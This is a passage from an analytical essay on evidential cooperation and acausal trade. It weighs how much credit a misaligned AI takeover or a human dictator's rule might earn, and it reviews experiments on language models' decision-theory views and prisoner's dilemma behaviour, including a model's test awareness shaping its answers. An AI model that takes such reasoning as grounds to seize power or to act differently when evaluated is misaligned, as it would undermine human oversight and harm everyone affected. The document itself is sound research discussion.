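But similarity doesn't settle the terms of cooperation. Oesterheld imagines that you and two other players can send each other cake but can't talk. You like vanilla twice as much as strawberry and have one cake of each flavor. The second player likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. All three are better off if you end up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second player with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But other divisions would also benefit everyone. Oesterheld proposes that all the agents maximize the same weighted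 sum of everyone's preferences, with weights chosen so that each gains equally. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the choice of terms as a bargaining problem in which agents are also unsure what the others want and what situations they face.

### Which values can take part

Oesterheld gives five conditions that an agent must meet to benefit from ECL. The table pairs each with an agent who fails it.

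| Condition | Who fails it |
|---|---|
| It cares about the state of the world | Someone who cares only about following rules in their own actions |
| It cares about places where other cooperators may live | An egoist who cares only about their own life |
| Others can work out roughly what it wants | A species whose values nobody elsewhere could guess |
| Others are able to help it | A species that cares only about its own members, who can't exist under our laws of physics |
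| Everyone gains if all cooperate | A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples |

The queen and the king each rule a universe with 100 tons of steel. If either uses steel for the other's goal, less is left for their own, so neither gains by cooperating. Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare, because most resources are better suited to some goals than others and many goals are compatible, as when a world contains both happy people and beautiful art.

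Finnveden calls your values *universe-wide* if you care about what happens everywhere, including in places you can never causally affect. More precisely, a large enough effect on those places would matter more to you than anything you could do nearby. Most people probably hold a mixture of universe-wide and local values, and ECL bears only on how they should pursue the universe-wide ones.

### How much more distant civilizations count

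Finnveden models how much more ECL should make us care about benefits to distant civilizations. You can either benefit your own universe-wide values by *x* units or benefit the values of a randomly chosen civilization by 1 unit. For each of N civilizations, the model has two numbers:

- *v*, its overlap with you, is how much you care about a benefit to its values compared with the same benefit to yours. It ranges from 0 to 1.
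- *c*, your acausal influence on it, is the probability that it makes the choice analogous to yours because you are alike. Otherwise its choice is independent of yours.

Let *f* be the average of *v*. Without ECL, a unit of benefit to a random civilization is worth *f* to you, so you should benefit your own values only if *x* is greater than *f*.

With ECL, you also count what your choice indicates about everyone else. If you benefit your own values, each civilization has an extra probability *c* of benefiting its own values by *x*, which is worth *v*·*x* to you. The total is *x*·Σ*cv*, where Σ means the sum over all civilizations. If you benefit a random civilization, each has an extra probability *c* of doing likewise, which is worth *f* to you each time. The total is *f*·Σ*c*. You should now benefit your own values only if

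x > f · Σc / Σcv

ECL therefore multiplies the worth of helping a random civilization by *m* = Σ*c*/Σ*cv*. To see what *m* depends on, let *g* be your average influence weighted by overlap, Σ*cv*/Σ*v*, and let *h* be your average influence weighted by lack of overlap, Σ*c*(1 − *v*)/Σ(1 − *v*). Since Σ*v* is N*f* and Σ(1 − *v*) is N(1 − *f*),

m = 1 + (h/g) · (1 − f)/f

Suppose that 18 out of every 100 civilizations share your values completely and the other 82 not at all. Your choice has a 3% influence on each of the 18 and a 1% influence on each of the 82. For every 100 civilizations, Σ*c* is 0.54 + 0.82 = 1.36 and Σ*cv* is 0.54, so *m* is about 2.5. Without ECL, you would help a random civilization only if it gained more than 5.6 times what you gave up. With ECL, that threshold falls to 2.2 times.

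These figures match Finnveden's own guesses. Finnveden sees a one-third chance of settling, after reflection, on fairly simple values, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them. In the other two-thirds of cases, Finnveden's values would be complex, and benefits to other civilizations would count for 10% as much as benefits to those values. The average overlap *f* is then ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10%, or about 18%. Finnveden feels "pretty clueless" about *h*/*g* but guesses one-third. With more thought, Finnveden would expect *m* to be between 1.5 and 10.

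The top of that range requires an overlap below 18%. If *f* is 18%, *m* can't exceed 5.6 unless our choices are more closely tied to the choices of agents who disagree with us than to those of agents who agree. With *h*/*g* at one-third, *m* reaches 10 only if *f* is below 4%.

Multiplying *m* by *f* gives the total worth of a unit of benefit to a random civilization:

f·m = f + (h/g)(1 − f)

With Finnveden's guesses, this total is 0.45, compared with 0.18 without ECL. ECL adds little for people who already care a lot about aliens. For example, if *f* were 80% and *h*/*g* were still one-third, *m* would be only 1.08. For someone who cares nothing about aliens for their own sake, the whole total comes from *h*/*g*.

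The model assumes that other civilizations face choices like ours, with similar gains on each side. Finnveden calls this assumption a bit shaky but good enough for a first attempt. Civilizations with purely local values have no reason to practise ECL, so their *c* is 0 and they add nothing to either sum.

A higher value for alien interests affects the ranking in two ways. First, wars matter more. Suppose again that a winner's neighbors hold five times its resources and that a war would destroy a tenth of what they have, or half a unit. If a unit in alien hands is worth 0.18 without ECL, the war does 0.09 of damage. With ECL, it does 0.23. A human ruler worth 0.3 leads an AI worth 0.1 by 0.2, so without ECL the human ruler stays ahead even if it is certain to start the war and the AI is certain not to. With ECL, the lead disappears if the human ruler is 88 percentage points more likely than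 the AI to start the war.

Second, ECL makes leaving space to aliens more valuable. Suppose a ruler is certain to expand, a worthless AI has a 50% chance of expanding, and the recovered share is 64%. If a unit in alien hands is worth 0.18, the ruler is better than the AI if the ruler's empire is worth more than 0.06 per unit. ECL raises that threshold to 0.15.

### Credit for a misaligned AI

Finnveden also considers giving weight to the values of distant misaligned AIs. If some of them reason about evidential cooperation as we do, our giving weight to their values is evidence that they will give some weight to ours. A takeover on Earth by an AI that shared their values would then be slightly less bad, because it would satisfy values that many cooperators hold.

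The adjustment has the same form as the total for a random civilization. If a winner creates value *u* per unit of resources by our own standards, and fully satisfies its own values, it is worth

u + r(1 − u)

where *r* is the ECL weight on the winner's values. This weight is our total influence on distant agents with those values, divided by our total influence on agents with ours. For someone who follows causal decision theory, *r* is zero. The adjustment reduces the gap between the takeover and a well-run human future from 1 − *u* to (1 − *r*)(1 − *u*), so an *r* of 10% makes preventing the takeover 10% less valuable. Halving the value of prevention would take an *r* of 50%.

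Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave us reason to care more than half as much about a random AI's values as about our own. The decisions of distant AIs may not correlate with ours at all, because their minds and situations probably differ from ours more than those of evolved aliens do. For example, humans today are deciding how to build AI, while a misaligned AI may be deciding how to use whole galaxies. ECL also gives us reason to care about an AI's values only if they are universe-wide and shared by AIs sympathetic to ECL, and many AIs may not have such values.

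Including AIs also adds little to the value of helping distant civilizations in general. Finnveden doesn't expect misaligned AIs to run many more civilizations than evolved species do, and our influence on them is probably weaker, so they can at most double *m*.

Even a modest weight affects priorities less than it seems to. People who care about the very long term often choose between preventing AI takeover and preventing extinction from other causes. ECL makes both aims less important, so its effects on that choice partly cancel. It makes preventing extinction slightly less important because aliens might settle the space that an extinct humanity left empty, and ECL gives us reason to value their settlement more.

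The example of the queen and king also shows why the credit isn't a reason to welcome a takeover. Suppose we gave our galaxies to paperclips, and a distant paperclip maximizer gave galaxies of the same size to human values. Even if our choices were perfectly correlated, neither side would gain from the swap. ECL gives us reason to help an AI's values mainly where this requires little sacrifice of our own, and losing the reachable universe would be about as large a sacrifice as anyone on Earth could make.

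### Credit for a human ruler

Human rule can earn credit in the same way, and the case for it is stronger for some human values than for an AI's. Finnveden points out that if people on Earth hold a universe-wide value, then minds very like ours can come to hold it. Similar minds elsewhere therefore likely hold it too, and their choices likely correlate with ours.

Suppose two factions, A and B, compete for influence on Earth. A supporter of A can spend money either on the contest or on something both sides want, such as preventing a disaster. A supporter of B faces the same choice on a distant planet. If the supporter of A chooses the shared goal, A loses a little influence here, but the choice is evidence that the distant supporter of B will do the same, which gains A influence there. Evidential cooperation therefore gives both supporters a reason to care less about which faction wins.

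Finnveden thinks this hardly changes what to do about present-day contests, such as those between AI companies, because they are not mainly about universe-wide values. A takeover by a ruler with a vision for the whole universe is closer to a contest over such values. Finnveden guesses that our decisions give at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share ours, so *r* might be 10% or more for such a ruler.

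Whether a ruler earns this credit depends on what the ruler wants. A ruler who wants as much knowledge as possible to exist anywhere, or as many worlds as possible to follow a certain religion, may share that aim with distant people who reason as we do. A purely selfish ruler shares no aim with distant egoists, because each of them wants comfort or power for themselves and gains nothing if a dictator on Earth lives in luxury. Since nothing we do here can benefit them, they have no reason to take part in ECL, and *r* is zero.

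A ruler might also want to fill space with copies of themselves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers people who each own a galaxy and can use it either to simulate themselves or to create something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. The ruler's wish for copies could be universe-wide if they cared about copies anywhere, but hardly anyone except near-copies of the ruler would share it, so *r* would still be tiny.

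However, selfish wants may need only a small part of an empire's resources. A ruler who wants no more luxury than one galaxy can provide could use the other billions of galaxies for any universe-wide values they also hold, and the credit would then apply to almost all of the resources. It would not apply if the ruler wanted unlimited copies or monuments.

Rulers driven by an ideology raise a further problem, because their goals may rest on false beliefs. Oesterheld asks whether cooperators should count what agents say they want or what they would want if they knew more. A thirsty woman may ask for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned. Likewise, a ruler who wants to convert every galaxy to a religion might lose that desire on learning that its doctrines are false. If cooperators count only preferences that agents would keep if they knew more, they will count this ruler's desire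 only if the doctrines are true or the ruler would want the same thing even if they were false.

ECL counts against a cruel ruler. Decision theory doesn't rule out cruel aims, and Oesterheld describes sadists who use the same reasoning to get one another more hours of torture. But many more value systems may object to suffering than share any one vision of a good future. In an example from Finnveden, ten times as many agents share your idea of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but you have half as much influence on each. Preventing suffering then becomes five times as important relative to creating good futures, so an empire that scored −0.2 because of the suffering in it would score −1.

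The table applies the adjustment to the earlier illustrative values of 0.1 for the AI and 0.3 for the ruler. The weights are only examples, and both winners are certain to expand.

| Case | AI takeover | Human rule |
|---|---|---|
| No ECL | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| AI's weight 6%, selfish ruler | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| AI's weight 6%, universe-wide ruler's weight 20% | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| AI's weight 30%, selfish ruler | 0.37 | 0.30 |

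The AI comes out ahead of the selfish ruler only if its values have a weight above 22%. That is less than the half that would surprise Finnveden, but doubt about whether the AI's values qualify would raise the required weight considerably. If they had only a 30% chance of qualifying, for instance, their weight when they did would have to exceed 74%.

### AI successors worth cooperating with

Some misaligned AIs might deserve more than a small consolation. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered this in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analyzed. Christiano distinguishes whether an AI can suffer from whether it has preferences that we would be glad to see satisfied. The second matters more in the long run, because an AI's preferences determine what it does with the universe.

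Christiano gives a deliberately implausible plan for creating a good successor. We simulate Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours. We then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Because they run on computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do, and an ecological disaster couldn't kill them. They might also find it easier to align their own AI, since it wouldn't think much faster than they do.

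We might agree to this because we could be on the other side of the same decision. If civilizations hand control to others that would have done the same in their place, a civilization that doubts it can align its AI still has some chance that a civilization with similar values will get control elsewhere. Christiano suggests letting the simulated civilization out with a probability equal to our estimate of the chance that it would have run the same scheme. The recipient must be one that would have done the same, because giving control to a civilization that would hand it to just anyone is no better than giving it to one picked at random.

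On Finnveden's numbers, a random evolved civilization that satisfied its own values would be worth 0.18 without ECL and 0.45 with it. If a successful attempt at alignment is worth 1 and a failed one is worth nothing, handing over control is better only if the chance of success is below roughly 18% without ECL or 45% with it. Christiano still prefers an aligned AI.

An AI that seizes power has passed no such test. Its makers didn't choose it for its willingness to cooperate, and its origin may be very different from that of any evolved species. It could still have decent values. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people are often pessimistic about such AIs because they picture paperclip maximizers. If that picture is wrong, the AI's *u* is higher by our own standards, with or without ECL.

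Most dictators would also do badly on Christiano's test, which is whether a successor would give up control to a stranger who deserved it. Seizing all power is strong evidence that they wouldn't. A dictator might still have universe-wide values that earn some credit, but would be a poor choice for a voluntary handover.

### Whether we correlate with agents who disagree with us

All this credit depends on our choices being evidence about what agents with different values do. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. On this view, ECL may give humans and early AIs no reason to act differently, and it probably gives advanced superintelligences no reason either.

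Jim Buhler gives a detailed version of the objection in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), but warns that it overstates how strongly Buhler believed the case. Buhler argues that two agents' decisions correlate only if both accept EDT, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Human reasoning depends on details such as mood and who presents an argument, so even the same person might decide differently on different days.

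In Buhler's example, the decision a woman named Alice makes after lunch is much more likely to match her own decision before lunch than that of a random alien who accepts ECL. Likewise, when two animals look and behave almost identically, the reason is usually a common ancestor and rarely convergent evolution. But a shared origin also shapes what agents value, so the agents who decide most like Alice will tend to want what she wants. She can't predict what the rest want, so if she tries to help them, she is more likely to waste her effort than to gain.

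In Finnveden's model, the objection implies a lower *h*/*g*, the ratio of our influence on agents who disagree with us to our influence on those who agree. The table shows how *m* changes as this ratio falls.

| *h*/*g* | *m* if f = 18% | *m* if f = 1% | Total worth of helping a random civilization if f = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 34 | 0.45 |
| 1/10 | 1.5 | 11 | 0.26 |
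| 1/100 | 1.05 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

When the ratio is 1, under ECL we should value everyone's benefits equally, as in Oesterheld's idealized case. When it is 0, ECL changes nothing, because although we would still cooperate with distant agents who share our values, we would already have been pursuing those values.

Buhler mentions a possible reply, that even very weak correlations could matter in a universe with enormous numbers of agents. But a larger universe also contains more agents who share our values. If the number who share our values and the number who don't are both a billion times larger, *m* stays the same. A reader of Finnveden's post made a related point about a wager that favors acting as if our choices correlate with those of many agents who are not exact copies of us. Those agents might still share our values, in which case the wager gives us no reason to promote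 other values.

Even a weak correlation with agents who disagree with us can justify helping them if they gain enough relative to what we give up. If *f* is close to zero and *h*/*g* is 1/1,000, we should help a random civilization whenever it gains more than a thousand times what we give up. In Oesterheld's example, you choose between 1 unit for yourself and 100 for others, so an *h*/*g* just above 1/100 is enough to justify helping.

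Oesterheld's main reply is that agents with many different values can adopt the same decision theory, because decision theory concerns how to pursue goals, not which goals to pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, for example, both reject purely causal reasoning but have quite different values. Buhler answers that two agents need more in common than a decision theory.

Finnveden draws evidence from people who care about the very long term. Some of them mainly want to create good futures, and others mainly want to prevent suffering. Members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, and the argument for cooperating is almost the same for both. So each person's decision may be nearly as much evidence about the other group's decisions as about those of their own group. Finnveden recognizes that shared values might still be one of the similarities that make decisions correlate,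 and the guess of at least 10% allows for this.

Another worry is that our choices might be negatively correlated with some agents' choices, so that our cooperation is evidence that they defect. Oesterheld finds this unconvincing. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would raise your estimate of how many others cooperate. Also, any number of agents can always make the same choice, but no more than two can always do the opposite of each other. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

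Buhler's point that we can't know what distant agents want applies less to help that benefits many kinds of values. Chi and Aldred suggest building AI systems that cooperate with agents that have other values, which would plausibly help many distant agents even if we can't tell who they are. Finnveden also guesses, without assuming much about aliens, that they probably prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbors to hostile ones.

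People who mostly accept the objection may still have reason to give ECL some weight. Suppose you think there is a 75% chance that *h*/*g* is 0 and a 25% chance that it is one-third, with the same influence on agents who share your values in either case. The average ratio is then about 0.08. When *f* is 18%, this makes *m* about 1.4, slightly below Finnveden's range. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which has published much of the work on ECL, no longer treats it as a research priority.

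The objection affects AI and human takeovers differently. If decisions are correlated mainly because agents have a common origin, a misaligned AI loses nearly all of its credit, since the distant AIs who share its values came about very differently from us. Humans who disagree with one another still have the same evolutionary history and often the same culture, so a ruler with universe-wide values might keep some credit. With weights of 0 for the AI and 10% for this ruler, their illustrative scores are 0.10 and 0.37. A selfish ruler stays at 0.30 because it had received no credit.

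## Whether the winner would cooperate with distant civilizations

A winner would cooperate through acausal trade or ECL only if it met three conditions. It must have universe-wide values, since otherwise distant civilizations have nothing to offer it. It must follow a decision theory that takes into account others' choices that are correlated with its own or depend on predictions of its own. And it must be competent enough to avoid binding itself to a bad policy before thinking it through. If a winner had a 50% chance of meeting each condition, and the three were independent, it would have a one in eight chance of meeting them all.

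| What cooperation takes | Misaligned AI | Human ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Universe-wide values | Present if it wants as much as possible of something anywhere, absent if it wants only its own reward or survival | Probably present in most people, but often weak beside selfish wants |
| A decision theory that counts correlated or predicted choices | Newer models favor one when asked, though some kinds of training push the other way | Almost nothing is known about autocrats |
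| Avoiding bad commitments | More skilled, but able to bind itself permanently and early | Slower to commit, but may ignore good advice |

An AI that wants paperclips to exist, no matter where, has universe-wide values, but many misaligned AIs might not. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes AIs that choose whatever earns them the most reward in the current training episode. Nothing a distant civilization builds could raise that reward, so such an AI would have no use for ECL, although a civilization simulating the AI could still reward it directly. Redwood Research also expects many misaligned AIs to have clearly self-regarding preferences, or to be quite unsure what they would value on reflection. A reader replied that an AI can be unsure of its own values and still expect other AIs to end up with the same ones.

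Human rulers are likely to be selfish, but most people care about something beyond themselves. How much a weak unselfish concern could achieve depends on how many others share it.

### A million owners and a single ruler

Forethought uses the term *moral public good* for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy and choose between copies of themselves and a good that everyone values. Each person values their own copies 1,000 times as much as the shared good and cares nothing for anyone else's copies.

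Suppose a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person. An owner acting alone gets 1,000 from using a galaxy for copies but only 1 from using it for the shared good, so everyone chooses copies and ends up with 1,000. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, there are a million galaxies of it and each person gets 1,000,000, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

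The agreement is hard to keep, however, because an owner who breaks it while everyone else complies gets 999,999 from the others' galaxies and 1,000 from copies, 999 more than by complying. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this. A contract that requires every signature fails if one person refuses, and one that requires only 90% tempts each person to let others sign instead. Someone might also edit their own mind to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favors spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

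If one of these people ruled all million galaxies, that ruler would get a billion from filling the galaxies with copies and only a million from the shared good, and so would choose copies. The ruler would be no more selfish than the separate owners were. Those owners funded the shared good because each gave up a galaxy in exchange for the other 999,999 owners doing the same, and a sole ruler has nobody at home to make that bargain with.

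A second example from Forethought adds ordinary comforts, which matter a lot at first but soon stop mattering. In the example, the world has $100 trillion to spend.

| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who can't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

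Wide ownership does better than one-person rule here only if the owners coordinate, because their agreement turns each dollar a person gives into $10 billion.

These results depend on people wanting ever more copies of themselves. A ruler of a million galaxies who had no personal use for more than one could devote the other 999,999 to the shared good without any partners. If a million people with the same limited wants owned one galaxy each, they would each fill their own galaxy first. If they also valued the shared good less than a millionth as much as their own wants, even a perfect agreement among them would devote nothing to the shared good. Forethought accepts that when wants are limited in this way, a dictator may devote more to the shared good than a coordinated public would.

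A person might also divide resources in fixed proportions, regardless of how much good each share would do. People who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. A ruler like that might devote 5% of an empire to the shared good no matter what bargain was available.

### Finding partners among distant rulers

ECL could give a sole ruler partners again, because a ruler who funds the shared good has evidence that distant rulers who reason similarly fund it too. Planning to cheat would be pointless, as in any ECL bargain. Forethought concludes that even a world dictator would get a massive "discount" on the shared good, but doesn't calculate how many distant rulers that requires. The arithmetic here extends Forethought's example.

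Assume N other rulers with empires of equal size, who each value their own copies 1,000 times as much as the same shared good. Let *c* be the amount by which our ruler's choosing the shared good raises the probability that each of the others chooses it. With one empire's worth of the shared good as the unit, our ruler gives up 1,000 in copies and gains 1 at home plus an expected *c*N elsewhere. The switch is worthwhile if

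1 + cN > 1,000

| Correlation with each distant ruler (*c*) | Other rulers needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 999 |
| 10% | more than 9,990 |
| 1% | more than 99,900 |
| 0.01% | more than 9,990,000 |

If the correlation is perfect, the bargain requires more than 1,000 rulers, including ours. A weaker correlation raises that number proportionally.

There could easily be that many. In Hanson and colleagues' model, each expanding civilization ends up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. By Ord's figures, the observable universe contains more than 400 billion galaxies, enough for roughly 13,000 to 4 million such civilizations. If a tenth of them had rulers of the right kind, there would be 1,300 to 400,000 of those. A correlation of 1% would be enough with 400,000, but it would have to be above about 77% with only 1,300. The whole universe may be far larger than the part we can observe, and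 Forethought thinks each dollar given up could bring more than 10³⁰ dollars of the shared good.

A larger universe also contains near-copies of the ruler, which can make the bargain not worthwhile. Suppose one in every 10,000 distant rulers is a near-copy who always makes the same choice as our ruler, while the choices of the other 9,999 have a 1% correlation with our ruler's. Suppose also that our ruler values copies made in a near-copy's empire as much as copies made in its own. For every 10,000 rulers, funding the shared good then produces about 1 + 100 = 101 empires of it, but loses one empire of copies, which our ruler values as much as 1,000 empires of the shared good. The ruler should therefore keep making copies, and adding more rulers in the same proportions doesn't change this conclusion. If only one in a million rulers were a near-copy, the ruler would gain about 10,000 empires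 of the shared good for each empire of copies lost, and the bargain would be worthwhile.

So the important number is a ratio, which Forethought defines as the number of correlated agents who share the unselfish goal divided by the number who share the selfish one, with each agent ideally weighted by its degree of correlation. Forethought's writers disagree about how closely people's values are tied to the way they decide, and therefore about how large the ratio is. Buhler and DiGiovanni raise the same dispute about ECL in general.

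The narrowest kind of selfishness is the easiest to overcome. Forethought notes that some people might value only copies that they themselves cause to exist. Such a ruler loses nothing when a near-copy elsewhere gives up its own empire of copies. If enough distant rulers cooperate, the gain will therefore always outweigh the ruler's own sacrifice, provided that the ruler cares at least slightly about the shared good everywhere.

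If a ruler did switch, human rule might become much better. Suppose an empire of the ruler's copies is worth 0.05 per unit of resources by cosmopolitan standards, and the shared good is worth 0.8. A 10% chance of switching then raises the expected value per unit from 0.05 to 0.125.

However, the goal that everyone shares might be a bad one. Forethought mentions that people could unite behind excessive punishment of wrongdoers, or behind leaving huge regions of space as nature preserves. Rulers might also bargain within a smaller group. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values the nation's benefit at 100 times the good that everyone shares. A billion fellow nationalists are then better partners than all 10 billion people, because 1 billion × 100 is ten times 10 billion × 1. Distant autocrats could likewise unite mainly around a love of order or obedience. Once many rulers care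 about the same thing, extortionists also know what to threaten.

### Whether the bargain reaches a misaligned AI

The same calculation applies to an AI, with its main goal in place of the copies. For example, an AI might want paperclips but also have picked up from human writing a concern for conscious minds that is a thousandth as strong. It might give resources to those minds if enough correlated agents elsewhere would do the same.

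Its difficulty is in the ratio's denominator. Hardly anyone in the universe wants more copies of one particular dictator, but many AIs might want what this AI wants, especially if similar training produces similar goals. If one in every 100 of the agents correlated with it shares its main goal, and all the correlations are equally strong, the ratio can't exceed 100. A concern a thousandth as strong as the main goal is then too weak by a factor of ten, while a dictator with an equally weak concern could easily pass the same test. Misaligned AIs with widely differing goals are therefore better candidates for this bargain than AIs that all want the same thing.

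An AI with a single goal and no lesser concerns could trade only by adjusting what it makes to suit others, which brings smaller gains than other kinds of trade. If two parties each own a galaxy and find a design that suits both almost perfectly, each gets at most twice what it had. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require one design nearly ideal for 100 different value systems, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

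The values the AIs share might also be worthless to anyone else. Forethought worries that the civilizations capable of ECL may mostly share a desire for things that help them pursue other goals, such as survival, growth and knowledge. A bargain among AIs to produce more of these would satisfy the AIs but might not create anything of value by cosmopolitan standards.

### What AI models say about decision theory

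An AI's values matter here only if its decision theory lets it act on them. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only box B get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking only box B. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the boxes and taking box A adds $1,000 either way.

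In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems of this kind. Some questions test understanding and have a definite answer, such as what CDT recommends in a given story. Another 130 are about which answer the model itself favors where the theories disagree. The researchers tested models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and found that models with a better understanding of decision theory agreed with EDT more often. A model's overall skill still predicted its attitude after they accounted for its skill at the story in question, which suggests that stronger models' better grasp of each story doesn't fully explain the result.

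Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same large model, reports the same link among recent Claude models. Understanding and agreement with EDT also both rise when a model thinks for longer.

The models may really be moving towards a third theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT). It tells you to choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of you. FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and about a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Anthropic found 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10. *Kimi likes causal decision theory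 more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which theory is right.

One of the 12 cases shows why the difference matters for avoiding bad commitments. A perfect predictor sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there is no scandal coming and you will pay $100 million on reading the letter, or there is a scandal coming, which will cost you $150 million, and you won't pay. Once you have the letter, paying is good news because it means there is no scandal, so a follower of EDT pays. But if scandals happen 1% of the time, someone who always pays gets the letter whenever there is no scandal and loses $100.5 million on average, including the cost of scandals, while someone who always refuses loses only $1.5 million on average. Mythos 5 refused. A winner that reasoned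 this way would be harder to extort than a strict follower of EDT.

An AI that follows functional decision theory (FDT) might also be less inclined towards evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) with strangers. FDT gives it a clear reason to cooperate with near-copies and with anyone who models it accurately, which covers most acausal trade. A weak statistical correlation with an alien who makes decisions differently may count for much less.

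### From stated views to conduct

Models do not always act on such views. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling each how similar its opponent was, from 0 to 100%. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it was, six of the nine always defected at 0% and began always cooperating at some point between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

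The AI models that cooperated mostly did so for selfish reasons, with little concern for the total payoff. Their written reasoning often treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice and calculated the payoff accordingly, much as a follower of EDT would. In a simple model by Kundu and colleagues, cooperation becomes the only stable outcome once each player expects that, if it changed its plan, the other would make the same change more than half the time. Most of the AI models were therefore slightly more cautious than necessary.

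Two of the results are bad signs for ECL. Cooperation was much harder to get when the game had more than two players, and ECL involves enormous numbers of players. The models were also poor judges of whether a similarity mattered. When the similarity score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models in that test recognized it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. An AI that made this mistake might give up galaxies to benefit distant agents whose choices had nothing to do with its own.

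Training can also change a model's views without anyone intending it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on prisoner's dilemmas against itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, two defectors got 0, and a defector facing a cooperator got 2 while the cooperator lost 1. The model produced 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely.

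If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator is paired with seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defector is paired with eight cooperators and seven other defectors, and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens defection until every answer defects and scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all 16 had cooperated.

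The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the games. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions from the 2024 dataset, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi never called it irrational to cooperate with a copy of itself in 20 attempts before training, but did so 18 times afterwards. Several readers objected that defecting was the right answer under this grading scheme, even for a follower of FDT, because the grades compared each answer with the rest of its group. If they are right, Kimi learned a general view about rationality from a quirk of the scoring.

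The experimenters think it very unlikely that companies will train models on games this simple, and expect a weaker push towards CDT in more realistic settings. One reader suggested that companies will want copies of their AI systems to work well together, so will train them to cooperate. Another replied that, for this purpose, an AI only needs to cooperate where cooperation has good effects. Such an AI could start from CDT and rebuild itself to be a reliable partner for its copies and for anyone who might later examine it. It would still have no reason to help civilizations that neither it nor its reputation can affect.

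The questionnaires also have limits. Mythos 5 recognized the letter problem from the published literature and wrote down what it took to be the "expected answer" before giving it. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice. Some questions also measure more than one thing. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program its user wrote will learn to follow CDT rather than EDT, and the model must decide whether the assistant has to warn her. A model could answer no simply because it thinks the matter is none of the assistant's business.

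A system that had seized power would also differ from the models in these tests. It would probably be far more capable, which suggests it would favor CDT less if the present trend continues. But it might have been trained much more against other AI systems, and it could rewrite its own decision procedure. It would also be choosing how to use galaxies it already owned, with no one evaluating it and no opponent able to retaliate.

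### How people choose

There is even less evidence about human rulers. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 users of LessWrong, an online forum where non-causal decision theories are popular, about nine times as many people favored taking one box in Newcomb's problem as favored taking both. Few dictators are likely to resemble these respondents. The survey also asked about an imaginary choice, and answers to such questions are no better a guide to how people would act than to how an AI would.

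People have had little practice with acausal cooperation, because nobody has a copy of themselves to play against. They do respond to similarity, but not always sensibly. Kundu and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful towards strangers who seemed to share their birthday. A ruler might feel kinship with distant autocrats for equally poor reasons, or feel none and dismiss the argument for cooperating as absurd.

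Unlike a misaligned AI, a ruler can meet the second and third conditions by following the advice of an obedient superintelligence. That advice would depend on the adviser's decision theory. If training had firmly committed AI systems to CDT, the ruler's adviser would reject ECL for the same reasons as an AI that had taken power.
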